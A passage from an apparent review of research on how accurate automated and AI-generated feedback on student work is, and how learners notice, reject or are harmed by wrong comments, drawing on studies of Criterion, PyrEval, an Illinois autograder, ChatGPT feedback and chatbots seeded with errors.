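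Weston thinks people can maintain that accuracy matters less in formative assessment only because nobody records the damage from errors, which lets them deny it. His point applies better to a teacher's spoken remarks than to software, which can store every comment. Herklotz and colleagues could count the faults in the Munich feedback because they had the comments. But stored comments help only if someone looks at them, and no researchers review ordinary practice sessions. Appeals are not a thorough check on grades either, because reviewers recheck so few of them.

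### Feedback that seems random

Wrong feedback may also reduce how hard students work. In *How Reliable Does an Assessment Need to Be?* (2025), on 100% Assessment, Allen remembers a childhood piano teacher who was full of praise some weeks and dismissive in others, whatever Allen had practised. Allen eventually stopped practising. She argues that students weigh effort against reward, and that they lose motivation when they no longer find the judgement credible.

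This is one person's memory, and her teacher's feedback seemed to have no connection with her playing, which is far worse than being occasionally wrong. Software that is right in 93% of its comments still rewards better work most of the time. Allen also concedes that a low-stakes quiz can work with imprecise scores if it gets students to think or revise, and that feedback on a practice essay doesn't need the precision of a life-altering decision. She is stricter about assessments used to plan the next lesson or decide which students get extra help.

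Credibility depends on more than accuracy. Copeland cites research in South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted AI as a marker, and such students may dismiss a correct comment. Swanson's student acted on the AI's comment believing it came from his teacher.

### Lessons built on a wrong diagnosis

Feedback guides what a learner or teacher does next. A language learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb may have done so for any of several reasons, and Knight and colleagues warn that confidently misdiagnosing the error can strengthen a misconception.

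In *Why assessment may tell you less than you think*, Rob Coe, a professor of education, imagines a teacher who ends a lesson with a single question, which 25 of her 30 pupils answer correctly. In his example, 11 pupils need the topic taught again, meaning that they have less than an 80% chance of answering such a question correctly. Only three of the 11 are among the five who got it wrong. If the teacher reteaches those five, she misses eight pupils who need help and takes up the time of two who don't. This happens even though she marks every answer correctly, and marking mistakes would make her choice of pupils worse.

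Coe's example also gives a reason to tolerate some errors, because he concludes that one answer should barely change a teacher's mind. If she is 80% sure that a student has mastered a concept, and knows the student's earlier results and classwork, a wrong answer should lower her estimate only to about 72%. For a teacher who reasons like this, a single false rejection does little harm. Software has less information about a new student. In Coe's simulation, if the student is known only to attend a secondary school in the UK, the same wrong answer lowers the estimate to 63%.

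Weston wants teachers to record and combine the results of many practice exercises, so that the overall estimate can be accurate even if some individual judgements are wrong. This helps whoever is estimating what a student knows, but not a student who has already read a wrong comment and believed it.

### Repair, low stakes and other sources

Bennett tolerates misjudgements in formative assessment partly because teachers can reverse them, but someone has to find a mistake before anyone can repair it. A student who thinks she has understood a topic has no reason to ask about it again. Swanson says that when he marked assignments only as credit or no credit, nobody caught the students who were practising something wrongly, and they carried the misunderstanding into the next unit. Later lessons do repair many wrong ideas, and students who get no feedback also carry mistakes forward.

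Practice is low-stakes in that it carries no marks, but a student who gives up a correct idea while practising may then answer wrongly in the exam, where a strictly accurate examiner will mark her down.

Learners may not report errors even when they can look things up. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from Stevens Institute of Technology, reports an experiment in which Tiffany Li and her collaborators planted errors in a chatbot for introductory statistics. The 177 participants had an online textbook, search engines and a small bonus for reporting problems, yet had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which works badly for people who know little. Li suggests saving such chatbots for later in a course, after students have learned the basics.

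### What strictness costs

Demanding accuracy usually means giving less feedback. *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (2023) calls high precision "imperative" before classroom use. Precision is the share of the explanations shown to students that are good. To achieve high precision, the software withholds explanations that it rates as unsuitable. The designers want educators to be able to trade precision against coverage, the share of faulty programs that get an explanation.

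Suppose 100 students submit faulty programs. On a lenient setting, all 100 get an explanation, and 75 of the explanations are good. On a strict setting, 60 students get one, and 54 are good. If a wrong explanation harms learning as much as a good one helps it, the lenient setting has a slightly higher net benefit, at 50 units to 48. If a wrong explanation does twice as much harm, the strict setting is better, at 42 units to 25.

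Software can respond when it cannot tell whether a solution is correct. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* recommends that the system then indicate its uncertainty.

Accuracy alone does not make feedback useful. No More Marking's *AI feedback* retells Wiliam's story about a teacher who wrote that a student needed to plan his scientific inquiries more systematically. The comment was accurate, but the student told Wiliam that if he had known how to be more systematic, he would have done it the first time.

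### What divides the two sides

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few questions that evidence can help to answer.

- **Do learners notice wrong feedback?** If they usually do, they can ignore it, and a mistake costs them little more than time. The case for strictness depends heavily on their missing it.
- **Does wrong feedback lower later performance?** A learner may believe a wrong comment for an afternoon and forget it, or may still be making the same error in the exam.
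- **Which mistakes do the most harm?** *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research on a programming course in which passing wrong work was particularly harmful because students found it harder to detect. If that holds generally, two systems with the same overall accuracy could be very different to learn from.
- **How common are the mistakes?** In AlGhamdi's study 7.2% of comments on lost marks were inaccurate. By the 1 in (1 + h) rule, feedback with that error rate still does net good unless a wrong comment does about 13 times as much harm as a right one does good. Daisy Christodoulou of the assessment company No More Marking, interviewed in Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, discusses an AI tutor with an error rate of just 0.14%. She calculates that it would still make about a million errors if every student in Britain used it for two lessons a week. For any one student, though, that is about one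 mistake in 700.
- **Are practice results really without consequences?** Weston would like grades to come from recorded practice. A school that followed his advice would turn a mistake in practice feedback into a mistake in a grade.

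## Whether learners notice wrong feedback

Researchers usually study whether learners notice mistakes in feedback by comparing a learner's drafts and counting how many of the software's comments she acted on.

The share of comments that learners reject doesn't show whether they notice mistakes. Suppose a program makes 100 comments on a student's essays, 80 right and 20 wrong, and she rejects 40 of them. If she rejects all 20 wrong comments and 20 right ones, she has caught every mistake, though she has also lost a quarter of the good advice. If she rejects 8 wrong comments and 32 right ones, she has rejected 40% of each kind, which she could have done by picking comments at random. A study therefore has to report learners' responses to right and wrong feedback separately.

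### Error codes on correct sentences

*The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It* (Lavolette, Polio and Kahng, 2015) examines how students respond to right and wrong feedback from Criterion, an ETS program that underlines errors in essays and labels them with codes such as "missing article". The learners were 32 students in academic writing classes at an American university, most of them Chinese speakers. Each wrote four essays over a semester and revised them with Criterion's feedback. At the start, the researchers told the students that the codes were not always right and showed them examples of correct codes, codes that misnamed a real error, and codes on text that contained no error. Few students get this much preparation, so learners elsewhere may notice less of the wrong feedback.

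The researchers checked 1,540 codes from the students' first and last essays. Of these, 75% were right. Another 14% pointed to a real error but mislabelled it, for example by calling a wrong verb tense a subject-verb agreement error. The remaining 11% were false rejections of correct text. Counting mislabelled errors as detected, Criterion's precision was 89%. The researchers then looked at whether students made a change related to the code in their next draft.

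| What Criterion flagged | Codes | Codes that students acted on |
|---|---|---|
| A real error, with the right code | 808 | 587 (73%) |
| A real error, with the wrong code | 138 | 100 (72%) |
| Correct text | 112 | 63 (56%) |

Students were less likely to act on a Criterion code when the text was correct, but they still tried to change more than half of the correct passages that it flagged. Lavolette and colleagues suggest that students were sometimes unsure whether their wording was correct. In one case, Criterion flagged a preposition in a correct sentence that began "Most of the citizens in this country". A fluent speaker would dismiss the flag, but a learner who finds English prepositions confusing has little reason to trust her own wording over the program's.

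The students' judgement improved the feedback only slightly. Of all the codes in the table, 10.6% were on correct text, compared with 8.4% of the codes that students acted on. In the process, students ignored a lot of good advice, as 219 of the 305 codes they left alone were right.

Students acted on mislabelled errors as often as on correctly labelled ones. A wrong label may do no harm, because the underlining still shows students where the error is. However, a student who reads "subject-verb agreement" beside "he lead the army" may change "lead" to "leads" when the sentence needs "led". The researchers counted any related change, whether or not it corrected the error, so their figures don't show how often wrong labels led to wrong corrections.

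Over the semester, the share of correct codes that students acted on rose from 66% to 85% among those who got feedback immediately, and from 69% to 79% among those who got it one to three weeks later. Criterion was no more accurate on the last essay than on the first. The researchers don't give the same comparison for codes that wrongly marked correct text, so students may have become better at judging the feedback or just more willing to follow it.

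Lavolette and colleagues see some benefit in software that is usually but not always right, because students have to judge each code, and advanced students may learn to edit their own work that way. The researchers regard this group as advanced, but the 63 changes to correct text suggest that many of the students could not yet judge the codes reliably. The researchers advise caution with weaker learners.

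Criterion also missed many errors. In ten essays, the researchers found errors in 206 sentences (strictly, main clauses with their dependent clauses), and Criterion flagged nothing in 95 of them. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that students miss such errors because they look only at what Criterion underlines.

### Missing ideas that the software marks as present

*Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, 2024) tested what students do when software passes faulty work, which the paper calls a false positive. Eighth-grade science students in the American Midwest designed virtual roller coasters and wrote essays explaining the physics behind them. A program called PyrEval searched each essay for six key ideas about the relations between height, mass and energy. Each student received a chart with a green tick beside every idea PyrEval had found and an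 orange question mark beside every idea it had not.

The students knew that the feedback might be wrong. The chart also had a column headed "My Confidence", which gave PyrEval's estimated accuracy for each idea, and students were told to consider it when they revised.

The researchers checked 360 of PyrEval's verdicts on the first drafts of 60 students and found that 91 were wrong. The table shows how students responded. Its first row follows from the study's totals, since students acted on about 80 of the 105 question marks.

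| PyrEval's verdict | Was it right? | Cases | Students revised that idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Yes | 81 | 58 (72%) |
| Missing | No (false rejection) | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Present | No (false acceptance) | 67 | 15 (22%) |

The 92% is evidence that students tend to act on false rejections, not that they are good at dealing with them. The idea was already in the essay, so a student who noticed the mistake could have left her text as it was, but students did that in only two of the 24 cases. In the other 22, they revised in response to the wrong verdict. Some may have known that the idea was there and reworded it so that PyrEval would recognise it, but a count of revisions can't distinguish them from students who believed the verdict.

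Students even acted on wrong question marks more often than on right ones. There were only 24 false rejections, so this could be chance. Or a student who has already written about an idea may understand it and find it easy to write about again, while a student who left it out may not know what to add.

False acceptances were more common. In 148 cases an essay lacked an idea, and PyrEval ticked the missing idea in 67 of them (45%). Students revised the idea in 15 of these 67 cases. They may not have noticed the mistake even then, because students also revise for other reasons, such as a sentence that reads badly. The study doesn't report how often students revised ideas that PyrEval had correctly ticked, which would give a baseline.

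Most students probably couldn't have noticed the wrong feedback. To recognise that a tick is wrong, a student has to know that her essay lacks the idea, and if she knew that, she would probably have included it. The confidence column wouldn't have solved this. If it gave 75% for an idea, she would know that about a quarter of such verdicts were wrong, but not whether hers was. All the students saw the column, so the study can't show whether it helped a little.

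In Dey and colleagues' study, students who left more of the false acceptances unrevised scored slightly lower on the post-test, but the relation was not statistically significant, and only 34 students had complete data.

### Students' estimates of a marker's mistakes

Learners may suspect that software makes mistakes without being able to say which marks are wrong. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) asked students in an introductory computing course at the University of Illinois how often they thought their marking program was wrong. The program marked homework and exam questions that asked students to explain in plain English what a piece of code did. It judged each answer by its words and pairs of words, and was about 90% accurate. The instructor had set it to favour passing answers, because he thought false rejections did more harm than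 false passes.

Seventy students gave estimates, and the researchers compared them with the program's real performance.

| | Actual rate | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the program failed | 10% | 48% |
| Wrong answers that the program passed | 15% | 17% |
| Failed answers that really were wrong | 94% | 55% |
| Passed answers that really were right | 76% | 85% |

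Students thought that the program marked nearly half of all correct answers as wrong, but it did so for only a tenth of them. By their estimates, slightly more than half of the answers it marked wrong were actually wrong, when almost all of them were.

The actual rates are consistent with each other only if about 35 of every 100 answers were correct. Of every 100 answers, the program would then fail three or four correct ones and pass about ten wrong ones, so false acceptances were nearly three times as common as false rejections. Nine in ten students believed that false rejections were more common.

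The students' average estimate of the false acceptance rate, 17%, was close to the actual rate, though probably by luck. Of the 22 students interviewed, 19 had never considered that the program might accept a wrong answer, and only one reported experiencing this.

Hsu and colleagues suggest several reasons why students overestimated false rejections. Students may remember them better, since people quickly lose trust in a program after seeing it make a mistake. They may also have read complaints on the course forum, where students who felt wronged were the most likely to post. And they may be unable to tell a false rejection from a justified one. To support this last explanation, the researchers cite earlier work by Azad and colleagues, in which students' appeals against a similar program's verdicts suggested that they could not reliably detect mistakes.

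If that is right, students often blame the software for their own errors. A student who writes a wrong explanation, gets a fail and decides that the software rejected her wording learns nothing from the result. Some students in the course also studied the grading software more than the code. Four interviewees tried to memorise the sample answers or their keywords. Another wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, although longer answers usually scored lower.

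The figures are rough because the students volunteered, few of them thought they were doing worse than average in the course, and many people struggle to estimate this kind of probability. But a gap between 10% and 48% is too large for rounding to explain, and it fits what students said in the interviews. To measure detection directly, researchers have to know which of a student's verdicts were wrong and how the student interpreted them. Li, Hsu and colleagues later did this in a programming course.

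### Rejecting a language model's comments

Older programs like Criterion mostly mark errors in grammar and spelling. Language models also comment on a writer's argument and evidence, and learners reject many of these comments. In *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback*, Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues (2026) asked 45 computer science students in Macao to write a 250-word essay in English, their second language, on whether AI may replace human workers. The students then asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for feedback and wrote a response to each comment.

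| Comments on | Number | Accepted | Argued with | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, such as grammar and word choice | 135 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Content, such as argument and evidence | 222 | 59% | 26% | 16% |

Overall, students rejected 38% of the comments. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report 45.9% in *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback*. Both studies involved 45 computer science students who used ChatGPT to revise argumentative writing. They were probably the same class, so the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Chen, Wei and colleagues also report rejection rates of 58.7% for content and 41.3% for form. These add up to 100%, so they may be shares of the rejected comments, in which case they don't show which kind of comment students rejected more readily.

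Neither rejection rate measures how well students spotted mistakes. Ziqi and colleagues did not judge whether the comments were right, and many of the students' reasons for rejecting them were unrelated to accuracy. One student agreed that his points needed more detail but left them alone because he would have gone over the word limit. Others found the feedback too long or repetitive. One wanted to use simpler language, as ChatGPT kept advising, but said his vocabulary was too small.

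Other students caught ChatGPT making mistakes. It told one writer to avoid jargon, and he replied that his essay contained none. Another complained that it had suggested a sentence she had already written. But such comments, which pointed out mistakes that weren't there or were irrelevant to the essay, made up only about 11% of the cases in which students found the feedback useless. In 67% of those cases, students said ChatGPT had misunderstood what they meant.

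A writer knows what she meant better than any program does, so she seems well placed to reject a comment that misreads her, but the misreading can also be a sign that her essay is unclear. One student rejected a comment because she wanted to stay neutral and describe both good and bad effects of technology. The essay question asked how far she agreed with a claim, so if the comment told her to take a position, it was good advice.

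*How Do EFL Learners Process and Uptake Criterion Automated Corrective Feedback?* (Hoang and Storch, 2024) reviews studies of grammar software, which also report very different rates of acceptance. Bai and Hu (2017) found that learners acted on 11.5% of the feedback from Pigai, a program that millions of students in China use. Other researchers found rates of about 50% for Criterion, well below the 73% that Lavolette and colleagues found for correct codes. Koltovskaia (2020) found that two learners of English accepted 57% of the feedback from the writing assistant Grammarly.

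Some of these learners must have rejected a lot of correct advice. The dissertation *Automated writing evaluation for formative second language assessment* found that 92% of Grammarly's flags were correct on 53 essay drafts by students writing in a second language. If Grammarly was equally precise for Koltovskaia's two learners, about 8 in every 100 of its flags were wrong, but the learners rejected 43 in every 100, so at least 35 of those 43 were correct.

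GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes. If students keep rejecting comments at the same rate, a larger share of the comments they reject will be correct.

### What helps learners notice

Learners seem to notice mistakes most easily when the feedback concerns something they already know. The student who knew he had used no jargon could reject the comment without any expertise in writing. It is less clear whether better knowledge of a language also helps. Hoang and Storch report that in Koltovskaia's study, the more proficient of the two learners thought harder about the feedback and made more successful revisions. But in 2018 Ranalli gave 82 learners of English an error-correction task with some accurate and some inaccurate feedback, and found no significant difference between the higher and lower proficiency groups in how accurately they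 corrected the errors. All of Ranalli's learners were intermediate or upper-intermediate, so the range may have been too narrow to show an effect.

The form of the feedback may also affect whether learners notice its errors. In 2021 Ranalli watched recordings of six learners using Grammarly, which usually supplies a finished correction. The learners treated the task more as proofreading than as a chance to learn. A learner who can accept a correction with one click has less reason to check it than one who has to work it out herself.

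Learners also notice when feedback contradicts what others have told them or what they already know. Some students rejected ChatGPT's comments because the advice conflicted with what teachers or classmates had told them, according to AlphaGalileo's *New Study Reveals Why Students Reject ChatGPT Feedback in Academic Writing*, a press release on the study by Chen and colleagues. In the Stevens Institute experiment with a faulty statistics chatbot, some participants checked an answer only when it clashed with what they already knew.

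But a contradiction helps only if the learner looks for it. In the Illinois course, students saw sample correct answers after every submission, whether the program had passed or failed them. A student whose wrong explanation had passed could have found the mistake by comparing it with the samples. Almost none of the interviewees had thought to do this, probably because a pass gives a student no reason to check.

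Low trust makes learners more critical, though not necessarily of the right comments. *Fallible feedback* asked 477 people to judge the accuracy of feedback on pieces of writing, attributing it either to a human tutor in training or to an AI tutor still in development. Some of the feedback was accurate, some inaccurate and some ambiguous. Participants were more likely to call the same feedback inaccurate when they thought it came from the AI, and they were more confident in that judgement. They were partly judging the source, which doesn't help them find the comments that are wrong.

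Learners may act on feedback even when they distrust it. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* describes an experiment in which students thought less of feedback labelled as coming from AI than of feedback labelled as coming from a teacher. Yet the students who saw the AI label made significantly more changes to their texts, possibly because students worry less about being judged when feedback comes from a machine.

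Distrust would be most useful if learners doubted the software on the points where it is often wrong and relied on it elsewhere. The students who used Criterion did not do this. The table compares how often five of Criterion's codes were right with how often students acted on them when they were right.

| Code | Share of codes that were right | Share of right codes that students acted on |
|---|---|---|
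| Capitalisation | 97% | 59% |
| Ill-formed verb | 95% | 85% |
| Preposition error | 74% | 51% |
| Extra article | 58% | 77% |
| Wrong article | 43% | 68% |

Students ignored about two-fifths of the correct capitalisation codes, although Criterion hardly ever made a mistake about capitals. They were more willing to follow its advice on articles, where it was often wrong. They may have thought capitals too trivial to fix, and articles are hard for speakers of Chinese, which has none. So they relied on Criterion most where they were least able to check it. Software could show learners how reliable each kind of flag is. PyrEval had a similar confidence column for each idea, but the eighth-graders who had that column still followed nearly all of PyrEval's false rejections.

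## What wrong feedback does to learning

A learner can follow a wrong comment without lasting harm. To find out whether wrong feedback lowers later performance, researchers need to know which feedback was wrong and then test the learner without it. Psychologists have done this most cleanly in laboratories, by deliberately giving people false feedback.

### False verdicts in the laboratory

In *Effects of Varying Feedback Accuracy on Task Acquisition*, Hirst, Reed and Reed (2013) taught people an arbitrary matching task on a computer that told them after each answer whether it was correct. One group always got accurate feedback. Three others got feedback that was accurate 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and they did worse the less accurate it was. When all feedback became accurate in a second phase, the differences between these three groups became less clear, but the earlier wrong feedback still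 held people back.

Hirst (2013), in *An Examination of the Effects of Feedback Accuracy on Academic Task Acquisition*, repeated the experiment with 64 undergraduates and about twice as many trials. The screen showed one of five invented shapes beside five nonsense names. The student clicked a name, and the program displayed "Correct" or "Incorrect" for two seconds. Sixteen students got accurate feedback throughout. The other 48 got some false feedback for the first 160 to 300 of the 500 trials, and the program did not tell them when it stopped. Hirst counted the names as mastered after 15 right answers in a row.

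| Accurate verdicts in the first phase | Students who mastered the names in that phase | Students who mastered them after the errors stopped | Students who never did | Average trials to mastery after the errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 14 | 2 | 136 |
| 50% | 0 | 12 | 4 | 102 |
| 75% | 4 | 10 | 2 | 54 |

The averages leave out the students who never mastered the names, which flatters the 50% group.

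The 50% group failed because nobody could have learned the names from its feedback. When half of the verdicts are false, right and wrong answers are each marked "Correct" half of the time, so the verdicts carry no information.

When feedback is 75% accurate, a right answer is marked "Correct" three times in four and a wrong answer one time in four, so a patient learner can still work out the names. But "Correct" is less reliable for a beginner than the 75% figure suggests. If she guesses among five names, she is right 20 times in 100. She sees "Correct" on 15 of those answers and on 20 of the 80 wrong ones, so 20 of the 35 answers marked "Correct", or 57%, are actually wrong. A student who already knows most of the names would see far fewer of these errors from the same program, because she gives fewer wrong answers.

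When only 25% of the feedback is accurate, it steers learners who trust the program towards wrong answers, because it marks them "Correct" three times in four. One student in this group chose "bifdo" 90% of the time when shown the shape called "zitaaf". Most students answered more or less at random instead of settling on a wrong name like this.

For some students, the harm seems to have lasted after the verdicts became accurate. The delay in the table doesn't prove this, because part of it is just the learning that students couldn't do earlier. But eight of the 48 students never mastered the names, although each had at least 200 accurate trials left. Hirst suggests that students had worked out rules from the false verdicts and kept following them. Luck or temperament also played a large part. Some students in the 25% group learned the names soon after the errors stopped, and the 75% group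 did not do significantly worse than the group that got accurate verdicts throughout.

Young children were less resilient. Hirst gave four preschool children four tasks each, such as finding a river on a map of Europe or identifying one of Jupiter's moons, with a different level of feedback accuracy for each task. A "correct" verdict came with praise and a token towards a toy. All four children mastered the task with accurate feedback, but none mastered any of the others while the errors continued, even when 75% of the feedback was accurate. Once the feedback became fully accurate, they mastered the remaining tasks within 10 to 68 attempts, and their speed had no consistent relation to the earlier accuracy. When the same answer earned praise and then didn't, one child asked, "Why do you keep doing that?" She still hadn't learned the tasks, because noticing the inconsistency didn't tell her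 which answer was right.

Another child in this study kept repeating one wrong answer although her feedback on that task was always accurate. The experimenter had been saying "Nice try" after mistakes. When he instead told her that her answer was wrong and that she might pick a different one, she eventually mastered the task. Accurate feedback can apparently also delay a learner for a long time if it is too gentle to understand.

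Brand and colleagues (2020) gave undergraduates a similar matching task, with feedback that was right 100%, 80% or 20% of the time and came after either every answer or every 25 answers. Accuracy had a significantly greater effect than timing. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the experiment, people who got inaccurate feedback were more likely to fail to learn the task, whether the feedback came from a person or a computer.

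Accurate practice beforehand does not fully protect a learner from later false feedback. In one experiment, undergraduates completed 250 trials with accurate feedback, then 250 in which some of the feedback was false. The more false feedback they received, the fewer correct answers they gave in the second half.

Buekers, Magill and Hall found something similar in 1992 with a physical skill. People practised timing a movement to coincide with the arrival of a moving light, and after each attempt some of them received a timing report that was wrong by a tenth of a second. Although they could see the light for themselves, they shifted their timing to suit the false reports. People who had first received 50 accurate reports did the same. The shift remained a day and a week later, when they performed the task with no reports.

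These experiments show that false feedback can stop people learning, and that they may follow it even when it contradicts what they see. The experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because a student using a practice platform usually also has a textbook, a teacher and classmates, while Hirst's students had only the feedback. Hirst also thinks it unlikely that teachers would give blatantly wrong feedback at such rates.

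In another respect, these results may understate the harm of wrong feedback. Hirst's program made errors at random, so a learner who tried the same name several times could in principle average them out. Real software often repeats a mistake, as GPT-4 did in the Munich exam, so trying again would not help.

### Wrong marks in a programming course

Feedback that is only occasionally wrong can still teach most of the material, but a student who gets a wrong mark on one question may do worse on that same question later. Li and colleagues tested for this in autumn 2021 in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois, taken by about 600 students who were not computing majors. Some homework questions asked students to explain a few lines of Python in plain English, the same kind of question that Hsu and colleagues had studied. A program marked each explanation right or wrong,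 with no partial credit. It was about 87% accurate, roughly as good as the course's teaching assistants.

The researchers recruited 70 students and analysed data from 65, excluding the others for reasons such as failed attention checks. Thirty-six took an online survey and 29 did interviews over Zoom. Participants first answered practice questions, six in the survey and eight in the interviews. After each answer they saw the program's verdict, some sample correct answers and often a diagram of the code. The verdict was always "right" on two of the questions and always "wrong" on two others, whatever the student wrote. The usual program marked the rest.

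The fixed verdicts were meant to produce false acceptances and false rejections. At the end, students took a post-test without feedback, answering altered versions of the same questions. The course instructor had mostly changed the operators, for example turning "less than" into "greater than", so a student who understood the original code could explain the new version. Students earned 25 cents for each correct answer on the post-test.

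The researchers could not randomly assign students to write wrong answers, so they used statistical models that adjusted for the question, its place in the order, the student and her confidence. The models estimate the chance of a correct post-test answer if the program had marked the practice answer accurately, and if it had marked it inaccurately.

| Practice answer | Setting | Chance of a correct post-test answer after an accurate mark | Chance after a wrong mark |
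|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (false acceptance) | Survey | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| Wrong (false acceptance) | Interview | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Correct (false rejection) | Survey | 67.0% | 36.3% |
| Correct (false rejection) | Interview | 67.1% | 61.7% |

Three of the four losses were statistically significant, all except the loss from false rejection in the interviews. After a false acceptance in the survey, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) were about 0.36 times what they would have been after an accurate mark. Under the model, there is a 94% probability that this figure is between 0.23 and 0.48.

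The study compares wrong feedback only with accurate feedback, so it can't show whether a student whose wrong explanation is accepted ends up worse off than if she had never submitted it. She does miss a correction, and the study shows that students often keep their mistakes. In 91 cases, a student experienced a false acceptance and then got the post-test question wrong. In 60% of these cases she repeated the same mistake or made more, and in another 26% she improved her answer without fixing everything. In the remaining 14%, she wrote an answer that would have been right for the original question, perhaps because she had memorised the sample answer or hadn't noticed that the code was different.

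### Why students kept their mistakes

Li and colleagues attribute most of the harm from marking wrong answers as correct to students' failure to find their mistakes, even when they could see the sample answers.

In the survey, students spent an average of 4.8 seconds on the feedback when the program correctly failed their wrong answers, and 1.4 seconds less when it passed them. Many interviewees skimmed or skipped the sample answers after a pass, and said they did the same with homework. One said that without the samples she would have thought, "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

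The verdict also influenced students who read the samples. Among students who had spent the same time on the feedback, those whose wrong answers had passed were much less likely to admit that they were wrong. Interviewees often called their answer "similar" to the samples when it contained a conceptual error. Others had understood the code but written an answer too vague to deserve a pass, and thought they had captured the essence of the sample.

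Together, these effects greatly reduced the number of students who recognised their own mistakes. In the survey, students who wrote a wrong answer had a 75% chance of recognising the mistake when the program marked the answer wrong and a 20% chance when it marked the answer correct. In the interviews, the figures were 73% and 37%. Students who recognised the mistake after a false acceptance were more likely to get the post-test question right. Spending longer on the feedback helped only because it made students more likely to see that they were wrong.

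The survey's recognition figures are weaker evidence than those from the interviews. Survey participants disagreed with a verdict by pressing a button to report a possible mistake, and 17 of the 36 later admitted they hadn't reported every mistake they noticed. The researchers dropped those 17 from this part of the analysis, so the 75% and 20% come from 19 people. The interviewers asked each student directly whether she thought her answer was right.

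Among students who didn't recognise their mistake, those the program had passed did worse on the post-test than those it had failed, which is harder to explain. Perhaps a fail makes a student begin to doubt her answer even if she still believes it, and she may word it differently next time.

### What false rejection did

When the program marked a correct answer wrong, students reacted much as they did to a deserved fail. In the survey, they spent more than twice as long reading the feedback as students whose correct answers passed, and in the interviews about a third longer. Many concluded that they had been wrong. Neither recognising the program's mistake nor the time spent reading made a significant difference to how they did on the post-test.

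The students' answers suggest why the damage was limited. In 23 cases, a student wrote a correct answer, got a fail and then answered the post-test question wrongly. In 22 of these, the later answer still showed that the student understood the code. Usually the student had reworded a good explanation and made it too vague. One interviewee read the samples to find other ways to describe the code and decided that she could leave out "from list x". She got the post-test question wrong because the course required answers to name the input.

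This still harmed her learning, even though she understood Python as well as before. The questions were meant partly to teach students to state exactly what code does, and she had unlearned part of that skill. A student who answers in her own words in an exam would also lose the mark.

The survey showed a large loss of learning from false rejection, but the interviews showed almost none. Li and colleagues suspect that the interviews protected students because an interviewer asked them after each question why they thought their answer was right or wrong. Explaining an answer aloud may have stopped them from abandoning it. The researchers suggest that software could do something similar by asking a student who disputes a fail to tick off the criteria her answer meets. To make false acceptances easier to notice, they propose that software list the criteria it judged a passing answer to have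 met. A student who reads that she has clearly named the input, when she hasn't, may notice the error.

Nobody has tested that explanation, and other explanations are possible. The survey's estimate for false rejection comes from only 19 cases, six of which ended in a correct post-test answer. Interviewees also spent several times as long on the feedback as survey participants did, and they worked in front of a researcher.

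### How far the results carry

Li and colleagues point out that they studied one course, one style of feedback and one marking program. The sample was small, the participants were paid volunteers, and about 68% of them expected an A. They took the post-test minutes after the practice, so the study did not measure whether the learning lasted into the following week. The post-test percentages are model estimates, though the raw results point the same way. In the survey, students got the post-test question right in 5 of 52 cases after a false acceptance and in 28 of 88 after a deserved fail.

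Because the verdicts were fixed, wrong marks were also more common than in the course. The program marked about 38% of answers wrongly in the interviews and 33% in the survey, compared with about 13% in ordinary use. Seeing so many errors may have made students more suspicious than they would be at home, which would make the harm look smaller than it usually is. Students who got several strange verdicts in a row might also have stopped taking any of them seriously, including the accurate ones.

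The sample answers make the study a fairly mild test. Plenty of software accepts an answer without showing a correct one, so a student whose mistake gets through has nothing to compare it with. A modern language model would usually explain its verdict, but a false explanation can leave the student with a new false belief. In 2023, Li and colleagues doubted that language models' mistakes would fit neatly into false acceptances and false rejections, and thought that fluent wording would make them harder to spot.

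### Errors planted in a chat tutor

A marker responds to an answer the student has already written, but students often ask a chat tutor about something they don't yet understand, so its mistake may be the first thing they are told about the subject. Trials of such tutors may not show the effect of these mistakes. In one described by No More Marking, for example, human supervisors edited the errors out.

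*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the Stevens Institute experiment with a faulty statistics chatbot. The researchers planted a specific factual error on the topic each participant was studying, and participants seldom reported the errors. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, participants who saw the errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group that saw none.

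That is a much bigger gap than in the programming course, but it measures something slightly different, because participants could still consult the chatbot while they solved the practice problems. Someone who copied a false claim from it into her answer would get the problem wrong even if she would have forgotten the claim by the next day. The researchers do report that errors participants failed to detect harmed both their learning and their confidence that they could learn the material. Participants also decided for themselves when to ask the chatbot, and the comparison was not fully randomised, so the researchers again relied on statistical adjustment.

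People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. People with little experience of chatbots reported fewer errors, and so did people whose first language wasn't English, perhaps partly because it is harder to find faults in a long, confident answer in a second language.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners seem to have stopped using the chatbot without putting the effort into anything else. Like PyrEval's confidence column, constant expressions of uncertainty don't help a learner identify which answers to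 distrust.

### When wrong feedback did no harm

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict everything above. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which worked through twelve mathematics problems on three topics. One group got accurate feedback from a language model, another got feedback that contained errors half the time, a third got feedback that always contained errors, and the fourth got no feedback. The researchers compared learners' scores on the same questions before and after.

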